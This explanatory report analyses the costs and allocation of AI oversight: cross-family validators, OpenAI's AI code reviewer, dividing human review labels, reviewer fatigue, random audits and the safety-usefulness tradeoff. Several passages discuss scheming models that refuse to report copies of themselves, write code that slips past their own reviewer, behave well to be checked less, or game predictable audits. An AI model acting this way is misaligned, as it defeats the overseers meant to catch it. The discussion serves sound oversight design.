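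Gorbett and colleagues probably understate the benefit of using a checker from another model family, because their models judged fixed statements that none of them had written. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) came closer to a validator's real job by having 37 models check each other's solutions to nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had accepted it. Checkers from another family gave the largest improvement, those from the same family a smaller one, and models checking themselves the smallest. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were better at checking other families but no better at checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work as they go.

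Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic, where a checker can follow the steps, and least with factual recall, where it needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. A checker from the same model family is therefore easier to justify for a calculation than for a claim that the whole family may have learned wrongly.

None of these correlations covers deliberate misconduct. Khullar and colleagues mention the long-standing worry that a model with bad aims might decline to report a copy of itself. A validator that did this would add nothing to the existing check, so 10% of harmful actions would get through instead of 4.2%, and nobody could tell this from its excellent results on ordinary mistakes. A validator from another developer is less likely to share the same hidden aim.

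A developer can use validators from more than one model family. Suppose checking all its agents' work with its own model costs $20 million a year. Also checking the most dangerous 5% with an outside model that costs five times as much for the same work would add $5 million. The outside model could be an open-weight one, which the developer can download and run on its own computers, so the transcripts need not leave the company. Such a model may be weaker than the developer's own, but it can still be worth the expense if it catches enough of what the developer's model misses.

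## AI code review at OpenAI

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same model to write code and to review pull requests, which are changes that engineers and AI agents propose to the shared codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents the reviewer as one defence against severe bugs that AI models may introduce, by accident or on purpose. Engineers can ignore the reviewer's comments, so it is worth running only if they find those comments useful.

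### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI applies a version of the break-even rule to each comment. Trębacz and colleagues write a comment's expected value as

chance it is right × loss averted − cost of verifying it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

Verifying an alarm takes the engineer time, whether it is real or false. A false alarm can do further damage, for example if the engineer tries to fix code that already worked.

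Suppose verifying a comment takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or $25, and a false alarm does another $30 of damage. A comment with a 60% chance of being right about a $500 bug is then worth $300 − $25 − $12 = $263. A comment breaks even when its chance of being right equals

(cost of verifying + cost of a false alarm) / (loss averted + cost of a false alarm).

| Subject of the comment | Loss averted | Worth making if the chance it is right exceeds |
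|---|---|---|
| Typo in a private notebook | $5 | Never worth making |
| Minor bug | $40 | 79% |
| Ordinary bug | $500 | 10% |
| Serious security hole | $50,000 | 0.1% |

The comment about the typo loses money even if it is certainly right, because it costs $25 to verify and saves $5.

The time needed to verify a comment is hard to predict. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled thinking several times that a comment was wrong and finding only after an hour's work that it was right. If verifying takes an hour, a comment about a $500 bug needs a 25% chance of being right to be worth checking.

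### Giving up recall for precision

The table compares two hypothetical settings, one that reports only high-confidence bugs and one that lists every possible problem. Both run on 1,000 pull requests containing 200 bugs worth $500 each, with the same costs as before.

| Setting | Comments | Real bugs found | Precision | Recall | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 150 | 120 | 80% | 60% | $55,350 |
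| Exhaustive | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 90% | $40,400 |

The exhaustive setting finds 60 more bugs than the selective setting but raises 790 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a bug costs more than about $750 and engineers verify every comment. If they get tired of false alarms and verify only half the comments, they find 90 bugs, fewer than with the selective setting.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy check, however good it is technically, so OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall. Better tools can improve both precision and recall. When OpenAI let a GPT-5 reviewer see the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

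By late 2025, the reviewer checked every pull request in OpenAI's internal codebase and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Many of these reviews start automatically, so their number is weak evidence that engineers like the reviewer. Better evidence is that many OpenAI engineers choose to run it before they submit their work. OpenAI has not shown how much of this use is due to the reviewer's high precision, but a competitor also chose to favor precision. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews.

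### How often comments led to changes

At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. If that were the reviewer's precision, the average comment in the example would be worth making if the bug it flags would cost more than about $74.

But a change to the code does not prove that the comment was right or that the author fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, simulated the histories of 441 review comments and tested a rule that counted a problem as solved once the commented lines changed. Where the problem remained, the rule wrongly counted it as solved 72.9% of the time. Because the histories were artificial, the real error rate could be much lower. The 52.7% may also understate precision, since authors sometimes put off dealing with a correct comment.

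Other companies' figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate of about 40% for a Google tool, but that tool checks code against written best practices.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written code. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that its reviewer still works well on AI-written code. This is weak evidence, because a bug that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing produces no comment, so it cannot lower the share of comments that authors act on.

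### Is checking cheaper than writing?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct code change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. They tested this with problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms, but recall fell faster on AI-written code as the budget shrank. The test probably overstates recall because it leaves out bugs the earlier reviewer missed.

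Spending at another company allows a rough comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that was spending $856 a month per developer on the coding agent Claude Code by April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a known bug, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 57% of the time and cost less. Anthropic sells a more thorough review by a team of agents, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic engineers mark less than 1% of that review's findings as incorrect.

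| Work on one pull request | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing it with AI, at the company He and colleagues studied | about $19 |
| Review by GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.50 to $2.03 |
| Review by Claude Opus 5 | $2.97 |
| Review by Anthropic's team of agents | $15 to $25 |
| An engineer verifying six comments at $25 each | $150 |

A review can cost a tenth as much as writing the code or about the same, depending on how thorough it is. The engineer's time can cost more than the writing and review combined. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, although an engineer could dismiss some of them in much less than 15 minutes.

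When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for more comprehensive findings, it caught about 5 more bugs per 100 pull requests and used slightly less compute, but it made about 1.5 more comments per review. At $25 each in engineers' time, the extra comments cost roughly $700 per additional known bug caught, though some of them may have pointed to other real bugs.

Checking takes the least effort when a single test can expose the fault. In one case, Claude Opus 5 ran the proposed code on nine archived web pages and found that it worked on only two. But the AI reviewers ran code in only about 8% of their steps, so they may be missing some faults that a simple test would expose.

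Showing that code has no faults can be much harder. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI models can prove that programs are correct, describes a model that spent more than $500 on one task and failed. A cheaper system proved 56% of its tasks at an average of $0.52 each, so a proof can be cheap, but a developer can't count on getting one.

Frequent checks can also cost more than the work itself. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), generating and scoring alternatives at every step raised a coding agent's total cost to 2.32 times the original. Checking only 4% of the steps raised it to 1.29 times the original, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did with checks at every step.

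Tests also can't show whether the code does what its author wanted or fits the rest of the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, and others broke other code or did not solve the problem. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

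AI reviewers have similar trouble with problems that depend on context or show up later. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found during review but 64.2% of those they found only after the code was in use. AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. Human reviewers were also better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

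### What reverted changes can show

A study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company where AI took over much of the code review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

Human reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier work fell slightly.

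This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers usually revert a change that visibly breaks something. But the share of changes reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, by April 2026, AI use had raised each developer's pull requests to 1.8 times the earlier level and reverts to 1.4 times. A group of developers that used to have 20 reverts among 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 among 1,800. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, even though the group had 40% more failures to undo.

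Engineers also repair many bugs without reverting anything. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times the earlier level, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. When they compared AI-written pull requests with developers' other work, they found that developers were no more likely to follow the AI-written ones with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the data did not show whether a fix was to the same code as the earlier pull request.

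Revert rates are an even weaker measure of review quality. If AI models write better code while reviewers get more careless, the rate may not change. Somebody also has to notice a fault before the change can be reverted. If subtle security holes rose from 1 to 2 per 1,000 pull requests and nobody found them for a year, they would not affect that year's revert rate.

OpenAI reports that fewer of its merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, but that measure also doesn't count bugs nobody has found. A more direct test would have engineers carefully review a random sample of pull requests that the AI reviewer had passed. Reviewing 200 of them, at an hour each and $100 an hour, would cost $20,000. If 2% contained a serious bug and the engineers caught them all, they would find about four that the AI reviewer had missed.

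### Paying for low precision against sabotage

OpenAI trained its reviewer to point out bugs that an engineer would want to fix. A model that inserted a flaw on purpose would have no reason to fix it, so the reviewer's findings have to reach someone other than the code's author. Trębacz also warned that a model might write code that gets past its own reviewer, so the share of accidental bugs a reviewer catches is a poor guide to how much sabotage it would catch.

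OpenAI acknowledges this limit in a related tool, which decides whether an agent may take an action outside its restricted environment. The tool blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* against treating it as protection from a scheming model.

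The comment rule supports a different kind of check for sabotage. If sabotage would cause a $10 million loss and investigating an alarm takes an hour, an alarm is worth investigating even if it has only a 1 in 77,000 chance of being right. Engineers would stop reading an everyday reviewer's comments if it were this sensitive, so the alarms should go to a few security specialists instead. The check should cover only the code where sabotage could do the most damage.

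Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 monthly pull requests touch such code. A thorough AI review at $20 each costs $10,000 a month. If it flags 100 of them and a specialist spends an hour on each, that costs another $10,000 a month, for a total of $240,000 a year. If the check stops half of all sabotage attempts, and each attempt would do $10 million of damage, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attempt is above 4.8%. Checking every pull request this way would cost $4.8 million a year. If that stopped no more attempts, the yearly chance would have to be above 96% for the check to pay for itself.

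Similarly, OpenAI already accepts more false alarms from the automatic checks it uses to train coding models than from the AI reviewer its engineers use. The training checks do not take up an engineer's time.

An everyday AI reviewer could even leave a company more exposed to sabotage if people relied on it too much. Trębacz has already seen people treat its approval as a sign that code is safe, although OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends it as an addition to human review. Suppose human reviewers would catch 30% of sabotage and the AI reviewer would independently catch 10%, for a combined 37%. If people stopped reading code the AI reviewer had passed, the company would catch only 10%, a third of what human reviewers would catch alone.

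## Dividing human reviewers' attention

A specialist who spends an hour on each alarm can investigate about 160 a month. An AI auditor with a false-positive rate of 5% raises 160 false alarms from 3,200 harmless transcripts. Finding and training another specialist can take months, so a developer has to decide which cases people review.

### The Neyman rule

Survey researchers have long had the same problem. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of interviews among groups of people. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) apply his rule to companies that use cheap AI predictions and pay people to check some of them. They call each human judgment a label.

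Suppose a developer wants to know how often each of its teams of agents misbehaves, and has people label a random sample of each team's transcripts. The spread of a team's labels is their standard deviation. The variance of the resulting estimate, which measures its likely error, is the spread squared divided by the number of labels. To keep the total error as small as possible, with errors on important teams counting for more, the developer should give each team labels in proportion to

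spread × √(importance / cost per label).

Take two equally important teams whose labels cost the same and have spreads of 0.5 and 0.1. The developer can afford 600 labels.

| Split | Variance for the first team | Variance for the second team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 300 | 0.00083 | 0.00003 | 0.00087 |
| 500 and 100 | 0.00050 | 0.00010 | 0.00060 |

The rule's split of 500 and 100 labels gives a total variance about 31% lower than an even split does. An even split would need 867 labels instead of 600 to do as well. This is another case of the equal-marginal-return rule, because at 500 and 100 one more label lowers the total variance by the same amount on either team.

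A team that is four times as important gets only twice as many labels, because the number of labels grows with the square root of importance. If the developer instead wants a single figure for the whole company, the number of labels is proportional to importance, so a team that produces four times as many transcripts gets four times as many labels.

For yes-or-no labels, the spread is 0.5 if half of a team's transcripts are bad and about 0.1 if 1% are. The rule therefore sends most of the labels to the team that misbehaves half the time. That makes sense for measuring rates, but 100 labels from the 1% team have a 37% chance of including no bad transcripts. If that team's rare misconduct could be sabotage, the developer has to assign the team more importance. It would need 25 times the other team's importance to get half of the labels.

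A good validator also reduces the number of human labels a team needs. Ye and colleagues start from the AI's average prediction and correct it by the average difference between AI and human labels in the sample, giving the AI more weight where its labels track human labels well. The number of human labels needed then depends on the spread that remains after this correction. If AI and human labels have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining spread is 60% of the original, so the team needs fewer human labels and reviewers can spend more time on work that the AI judges badly.

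### Learning where labels are needed

Nobody knows these spreads in advance. Ye and colleagues begin with three labels per task and re-estimate a task's spread after each new one. The next label goes to the task with the highest value of

importance × estimated variance / (cost × labels so far²),

where the variance is the spread squared. If two equally important tasks have variances of 4 and 1 and ten labels each, the values are 0.04 and 0.01, so the first task gets the next label.

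The method also raises the estimated variance of tasks with few labels, because the first few can agree by chance. If 10% of a team's transcripts are bad, there is a 73% chance that the first three labels agree, which makes the variance look like zero. The team might then never get another label, so the adjustment ensures that every task keeps getting some.

In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even split for the same accuracy. On a real survey of 68 questions, where an AI model predicted people's answers, it saved at most 4.5% of labels. At $50 per label, that is up to $4,500 on a budget of $100,000. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. One reason is that a run of similar answers to a yes-or-no question makes the answers look less varied than they are, so the method shifts labels to other questions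 while the estimate is still poor.

A developer with a few hundred labels and dozens of tasks should therefore probably divide the labels evenly, unless it already knows that some tasks matter far more than others. When Ye and colleagues made up scenarios in which importance, cost and spread varied together, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an even split. Importance probably varies more in AI control than in a survey, and a developer can estimate it without buying any labels. The researchers mention audits of AI output as another use for the method but did not test it for that purpose.

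### When reviewers get tired

The Neyman rule assumes that a reviewer's five-hundredth label is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption for people who approve or reject a coding agent's actions. A validator gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold are escalated to a person. If reviewers never tired, the best policy would be to escalate almost everything, because Turan counts letting through one of the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

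Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. Harmless requests therefore use up attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one later.

Suppose the reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews, and 20 dangerous actions are spread evenly among 80 harmless ones. If the reviewer checks all 100, they catch about 11 of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a validator clears 60 of the harmless actions without review, but also wrongly clears 3 dangerous ones. The reviewer then checks only 37 actions and catches about 16 of the 17 dangerous ones among them. The company stops about five more dangerous actions than it would without the validator, despite the validator's mistakes.

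Turan chose 125 actions, deliberately including many hard cases, labelled them by hand, and ran the model on them. The table shows the results for reviewers with different amounts of stamina.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

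These results come from a model, not a trial on people, and Turan says the optimum follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages won't carry over to ordinary use, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. In the earlier example with 100 harmful actions in 1,000,000, escalating 64% would mean escalating 640,000 requests.

Whether an action is dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. Turan had an AI model label the actions while playing three different roles, and it labeled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one.

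### Evidence from real reviewers

Real reviewers seem to become less careful as they review more. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects. The share approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, which looks more like habit than a response to better code. The study covers months of reviewing, so it can't show how fast a person tires within a day.

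Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed about agents and files. Some users had switched it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines, so a company should be slow to treat them as a reason to give an agent more freedom.

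*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the example with 100 requests, a second reviewer would raise the number of dangerous actions caught from about 11 to 17, and four reviewers with 25 requests each would catch all 20.

To find out where the limit is, a company can plant known errors among the requests. Planting one in every 50 requests takes up about 2% of reviewers' time, and with 100 planted errors the company can measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) also budgets for bonuses for people who get such hidden test cases right, since reviewers with AI assistance may otherwise leave the work to the AI.

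### Putting review where it helps most

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) looks for the least oversight that achieves the quality a company needs. Reviewers should spend their time where they improve the result most. They rarely find errors in the work of an agent that is nearly always right. If most of an agent's work is wrong, people end up redoing it.

In Azevedo's formula, the amount of reviewed work to give an agent is proportional to

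p × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of its work that is right before anyone corrects it. This is highest at 75%. An agent that is right half of the time gets 77% as much, and one that is right 99% of the time gets 30% as much. The peak depends on how Azevedo chose to measure the cost of oversight. With a simpler cost that rises with the square of the work assigned, whatever the agent's competence, the best agent would get the most work.

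A more useful result is the amount of review a company needs. If reviewers correct the errors they catch, the share of finished work that is right equals

p + (1 − p) × catch rate × share reviewed.

Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors and the company needs 80% of the finished work to be right. People then have to review 85% of the work. With an agent that is right 70% of the time, they have to review only 51%. But if tired reviewers catch only half of the first agent's errors, 77.5% of the work is right even when they review everything. The company would then need a better agent or better reviewers, because no way of dividing the reviewers' time could reach 80%.

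Good reviewers can also make an agent look better than it is. If an agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the 90% might halve the amount of review, and the share of finished work that is right would fall to 78%. Azevedo recommends recording how good the work was both before and after correction.

The theory assumes that each piece of work is simply right or wrong, that errors at different steps are independent and that the catch rate is fixed. Turan's model contradicts the last assumption. Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions and did not compare it with other good allocation methods. The theory also assumes that agents don't adapt to being checked. This matters most for AI control, because an agent that behaved well in order to be checked less would succeed.

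### How developers choose what to check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. None of the developers described anything like a formula for dividing their attention.

They supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched an agent closely as it worked, probably because they had already broken the work into small pieces. One explained that a small task leaves less room for error. Neither the Neyman rule nor Azevedo's formula accounts for this preparation, which reduces the amount of review needed.

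To save time on the final review, developers skimmed, treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and treated passing tests as evidence that the code was right. They gave more attention to important work. One developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The developers' response to uncertainty was much harder to defend, because several trusted the agent more when they didn't know the subject, for example when it used an unfamiliar software library. Under the Neyman rule, work where the AI's judgment is less reliable would get more attention, but a review adds little if the developer can't judge the code, so it would be better to pass such code to somebody who knows the library. One developer ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although models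 often make the same mistakes.

Money had little influence on what these developers checked. Most worked at well-resourced companies with generous limits on AI use, so they were mainly short of time and attention. They had to reread the code after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others. If each reading takes half an hour, three rounds of fixes turn a half-hour review into a two-hour one.

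Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that money may matter more at poorer companies. Longer tasks may also have made supervision harder since 2025. But the interviews suggest that giving such developers a bigger compute budget would not alone get more code reviewed.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Reviewers' labels can also train a validator. A developer must then choose between many labels from a cheap source that is often wrong and a few from careful experts. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this choice on yes-or-no questions about language. They priced a good label at $1 and a cheap one, which came from a small AI model, at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones.

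The table shows the best mix they found at each budget. The last column follows from the prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap | Share of money spent on cheap labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Cheap labels are right often enough to teach the model roughly what the task is. After a while, the model learns little more from them, and good labels become the better purchase. If a good label really costs $50 and a cheap one $5, the $257 budget corresponds to about $13,000 and the $4,097 budget to about $205,000.

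Some improvements cost almost nothing. With a budget of $65, adding two worked examples to the model's instructions raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. In a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. If that trend has continued, a developer training one of today's models should lean towards a few good labels, provided the model already has the relevant knowledge.

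Later work has mostly used AI for the easy labels and people for the rest. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that buys expert labels only where the AI is too uncertain to meet a set limit on errors. In one test with two AI models, each model used alone saved 14% or less of the cost of expert labels, but choosing the better model for each article saved about 42%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes training models to score other models' answers. Human effort accounted for a couple of percent of the final training data but produced most of the improvement. Fewer than 20 trained people did that work over about nine months.

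*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a fixed budget between having human reviewers label an AI's outputs and having them compare one output with another. The method randomly chooses which kind of judgment to buy for each output, with odds calculated from the budget.

### Leaving some review to chance

A serious objection to all these rules is that they leave some work with little or no review. If a developer always reviews the highest-scoring work, an agent that could predict the scores would know which work nobody checks. The Neyman rule never drops a task completely, but it gives very little attention to work that nearly always looks fine. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the spread is 0.01, and the task gets a fiftieth as many labels as an equally important task where half the transcripts are bad.

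The usual response is to choose some reviews at random. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) randomises its audits on the grounds that predictable audits don't work against an agent that games the system. The agent may know that 1% of low-priority work gets reviewed without knowing which pieces will be chosen.

Random review can also discourage misconduct. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow the reasoning from the economics of crime. Misconduct doesn't pay if

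chance of review × (reward for good conduct − penalty for misconduct) > gain from misconduct.

The formula assumes that a review always uncovers the misconduct. The difference between reward and penalty must then be more than 20 times the gain if the chance of review is 5%, and more than 100 times if it is 1%. For an AI model, the rewards and penalties come during training, so catching a model after training deters misconduct this way only if the developer trains on the case.

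The same reasoning suggests that an auditor tends to check less when an agent behaves well, because it finds little. Misconduct then becomes worthwhile for the agent again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the rewards of both the agent and the auditor during training, which reduced made-up answers in programming tasks by up to 52%. Reviewing a fixed share of the work at random is a simpler safeguard, because the share doesn't shrink when the auditor finds little.

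Random review is a slow way to find rare problems. If 10% of cases are bad, a reviewer who never misses one needs 29 random reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 1% it takes 299 reviews, and at 0.1% it takes 2,995, which would cost about $150,000 at $50 each. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes testing whether people still understand research done by AI, therefore recommends choosing some cases by signs of risk and others at random. Choosing by risk helps to find rare failures early, while the random portion, possibly spread across different parts of the organisation, shows whether things are getting better or worse. The random portion also turns up failures nobody thought to look for.

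Setting aside some reviews in this way reduces accuracy only slightly, because accuracy changes slowly near the best split. In the example with 600 labels, moving 50 from the first team to the neglected second team gives the second team 50% more labels and raises the total variance by less than 4%.

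## How a company trades safety against usefulness

All these rules divide a budget that somebody has already set. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has a simple model of what determines its size, described in Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, an AI developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. That limit is its safety budget, which it spends on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. A small budget covers monitoring and similar measures, while a large one might mean not training or releasing a model whose risks the developer can't reduce enough.

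Risk can fall because researchers find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or because somebody persuades the developer to give up more usefulness.

### What counts as safety and usefulness

Shlegeris has defined safety and usefulness in several ways. In one, safety is the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe by acting on bad aims, and usefulness is the chance that nobody else causes one. A developer that holds back makes its own AI safer but gives careless competitors time to catch up.

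Usefulness can also mean how fast the developer progresses, compared with how fast it would if it ignored the risk from its own AI. A safety measure might delay the developer as much as slowing all its staff and computers by 20%, so that a year's work takes 15 months. That delay is far greater than the one from OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, which applies only to the monitored compute and takes little staff time.

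For control research, Redwood Research defines safety as how well things go if the model is scheming, and usefulness as how well they go if it isn't. In practice it treats safety as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the model is scheming, because it assumes that nothing else about using such a model matters nearly as much.

### The tradeoff in numbers

Suppose a developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer takes no precautions. The developer adopts the most efficient measures first, so each further bit of slowdown buys less safety. One simple curve with this shape is

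risk = 20% / (1 + slowdown / 5%).

| Slowdown | Risk with today's techniques | Risk if every technique cost half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.2% |

Economists call this kind of curve a Pareto frontier. A developer can't get below it with today's techniques, but can easily end up above it by choosing the wrong measures.

A developer willing to slow down by 5% has a risk of 10%. Accepting a 10% slowdown would cut the risk to 6.7%, and so would techniques that work as well with half the slowdown. The advantage of better techniques is that nobody has to persuade the developer to slow down by another 5%.

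### A developer that shares the concern

The model fits best when the developer shares the beliefs and aims of the people who want safety, but is in a hurry. For example, the developer may have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up.

Suppose each 1% of slowdown adds one percentage point to the chance that a competitor causes a catastrophe. The combined risk from the competitor and the developer's own AI is then 20% with no slowdown, 15% with a 5% slowdown and 16.7% with a 10% slowdown. A 5% slowdown is best, even though a larger one would make the developer's own AI safer. If every technique slowed the developer half as much, the best slowdown would be about 4.6% and the combined risk 11.6%, so the developer would use a little of the improvement to go faster.

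Oddly, making such a developer more capable increases its safety budget, because it loses less by slowing down. If it were so far ahead that each 1% of slowdown added only a quarter of a point of outside risk, it would do best to slow down by 15%, which would cut its own AI's risk to 5%. In an economic model from *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety likewise tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when competitors are evenly matched. Shlegeris expects the effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. So a company that says it must race ahead to be careful later may not keep the lead it is relying on.

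Better information about the risk also helps. Suppose the 20% risk consists of a 40% chance that the model is scheming and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. With a perfect test for scheming, a developer that still had to use the model would slow down by about 11% if it was scheming and not at all if it wasn't. The combined risk would average about 10.6%, which is lower than if every safety technique slowed the developer half as much. Real tests for scheming are far from perfect, but the example suggests that evidence about which models are dangerous can help as much as safeguards that cause less slowdown.

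### A developer with little will to act

Shlegeris also considers developers that care much less about these risks. In that case, usefulness means whatever the developer wants, and safety means whatever the person pressing for safety wants. Their goals overlap somewhat, since neither wants AI to take over.

Sometimes they disagree only about the facts. In the example, a developer that put the initial risk at 5% instead of 20% would see no reason to slow down. If evidence raised its estimate to 10%, it would slow down by about 2%. Providing evidence is an amicable way to increase a safety budget, because a developer that changes its mind will be glad to have the evidence.

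Employees whom the company badly wants to keep may also be able to bargain for policy changes by threatening to quit. If the company agrees to make changes up to a fixed total cost and lets the employees choose them, they will choose those that reduce risk most. They can also see whether the company keeps its word, because they work there.

### When the pressure comes from outside

This model of the tradeoff fails when a developer acts to satisfy people whose beliefs differ from its own, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies them while giving up the least. The table gives three invented options.

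| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in risk | Cut in public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the agents that work on new models | $20 million | 3 points | 5% |
| Investigating every serious incident | $10 million | 1 point | 15% |
| Publishing a handsome safety report | $1 million | 0.1 points | 50% |

Well-informed employees with $30 million to spend would choose monitoring and investigations, which cut risk by 4 points. A company that wants to halve the criticism would publish the report and do nothing else. The price of monitoring would have to fall enormously to change its decision. Stronger criticism might get it to also pay for investigations, but monitoring, the most valuable measure, would still be the last one it would pay for.

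Outside risk assessors can have a similar effect. They have to justify their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on problems they can explain, and the company works on those. Laws that require particular safeguards have other weaknesses. Legislators must pick the safeguards in advance, they favour ones that outsiders can verify, and companies may lobby to change the requirements.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, suggested several possible rules for American AI developers in August 2026. One would reserve a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25%, for safety work done in the open. Another would cap risk, with outside assessors enforcing the limit. Regulators could check the share of compute fairly easily, but a company could spend it on work that hardly reduces risk. A cap on risk would let the company look for the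 cheapest way to comply, which is how it should behave under the safety-usefulness model.

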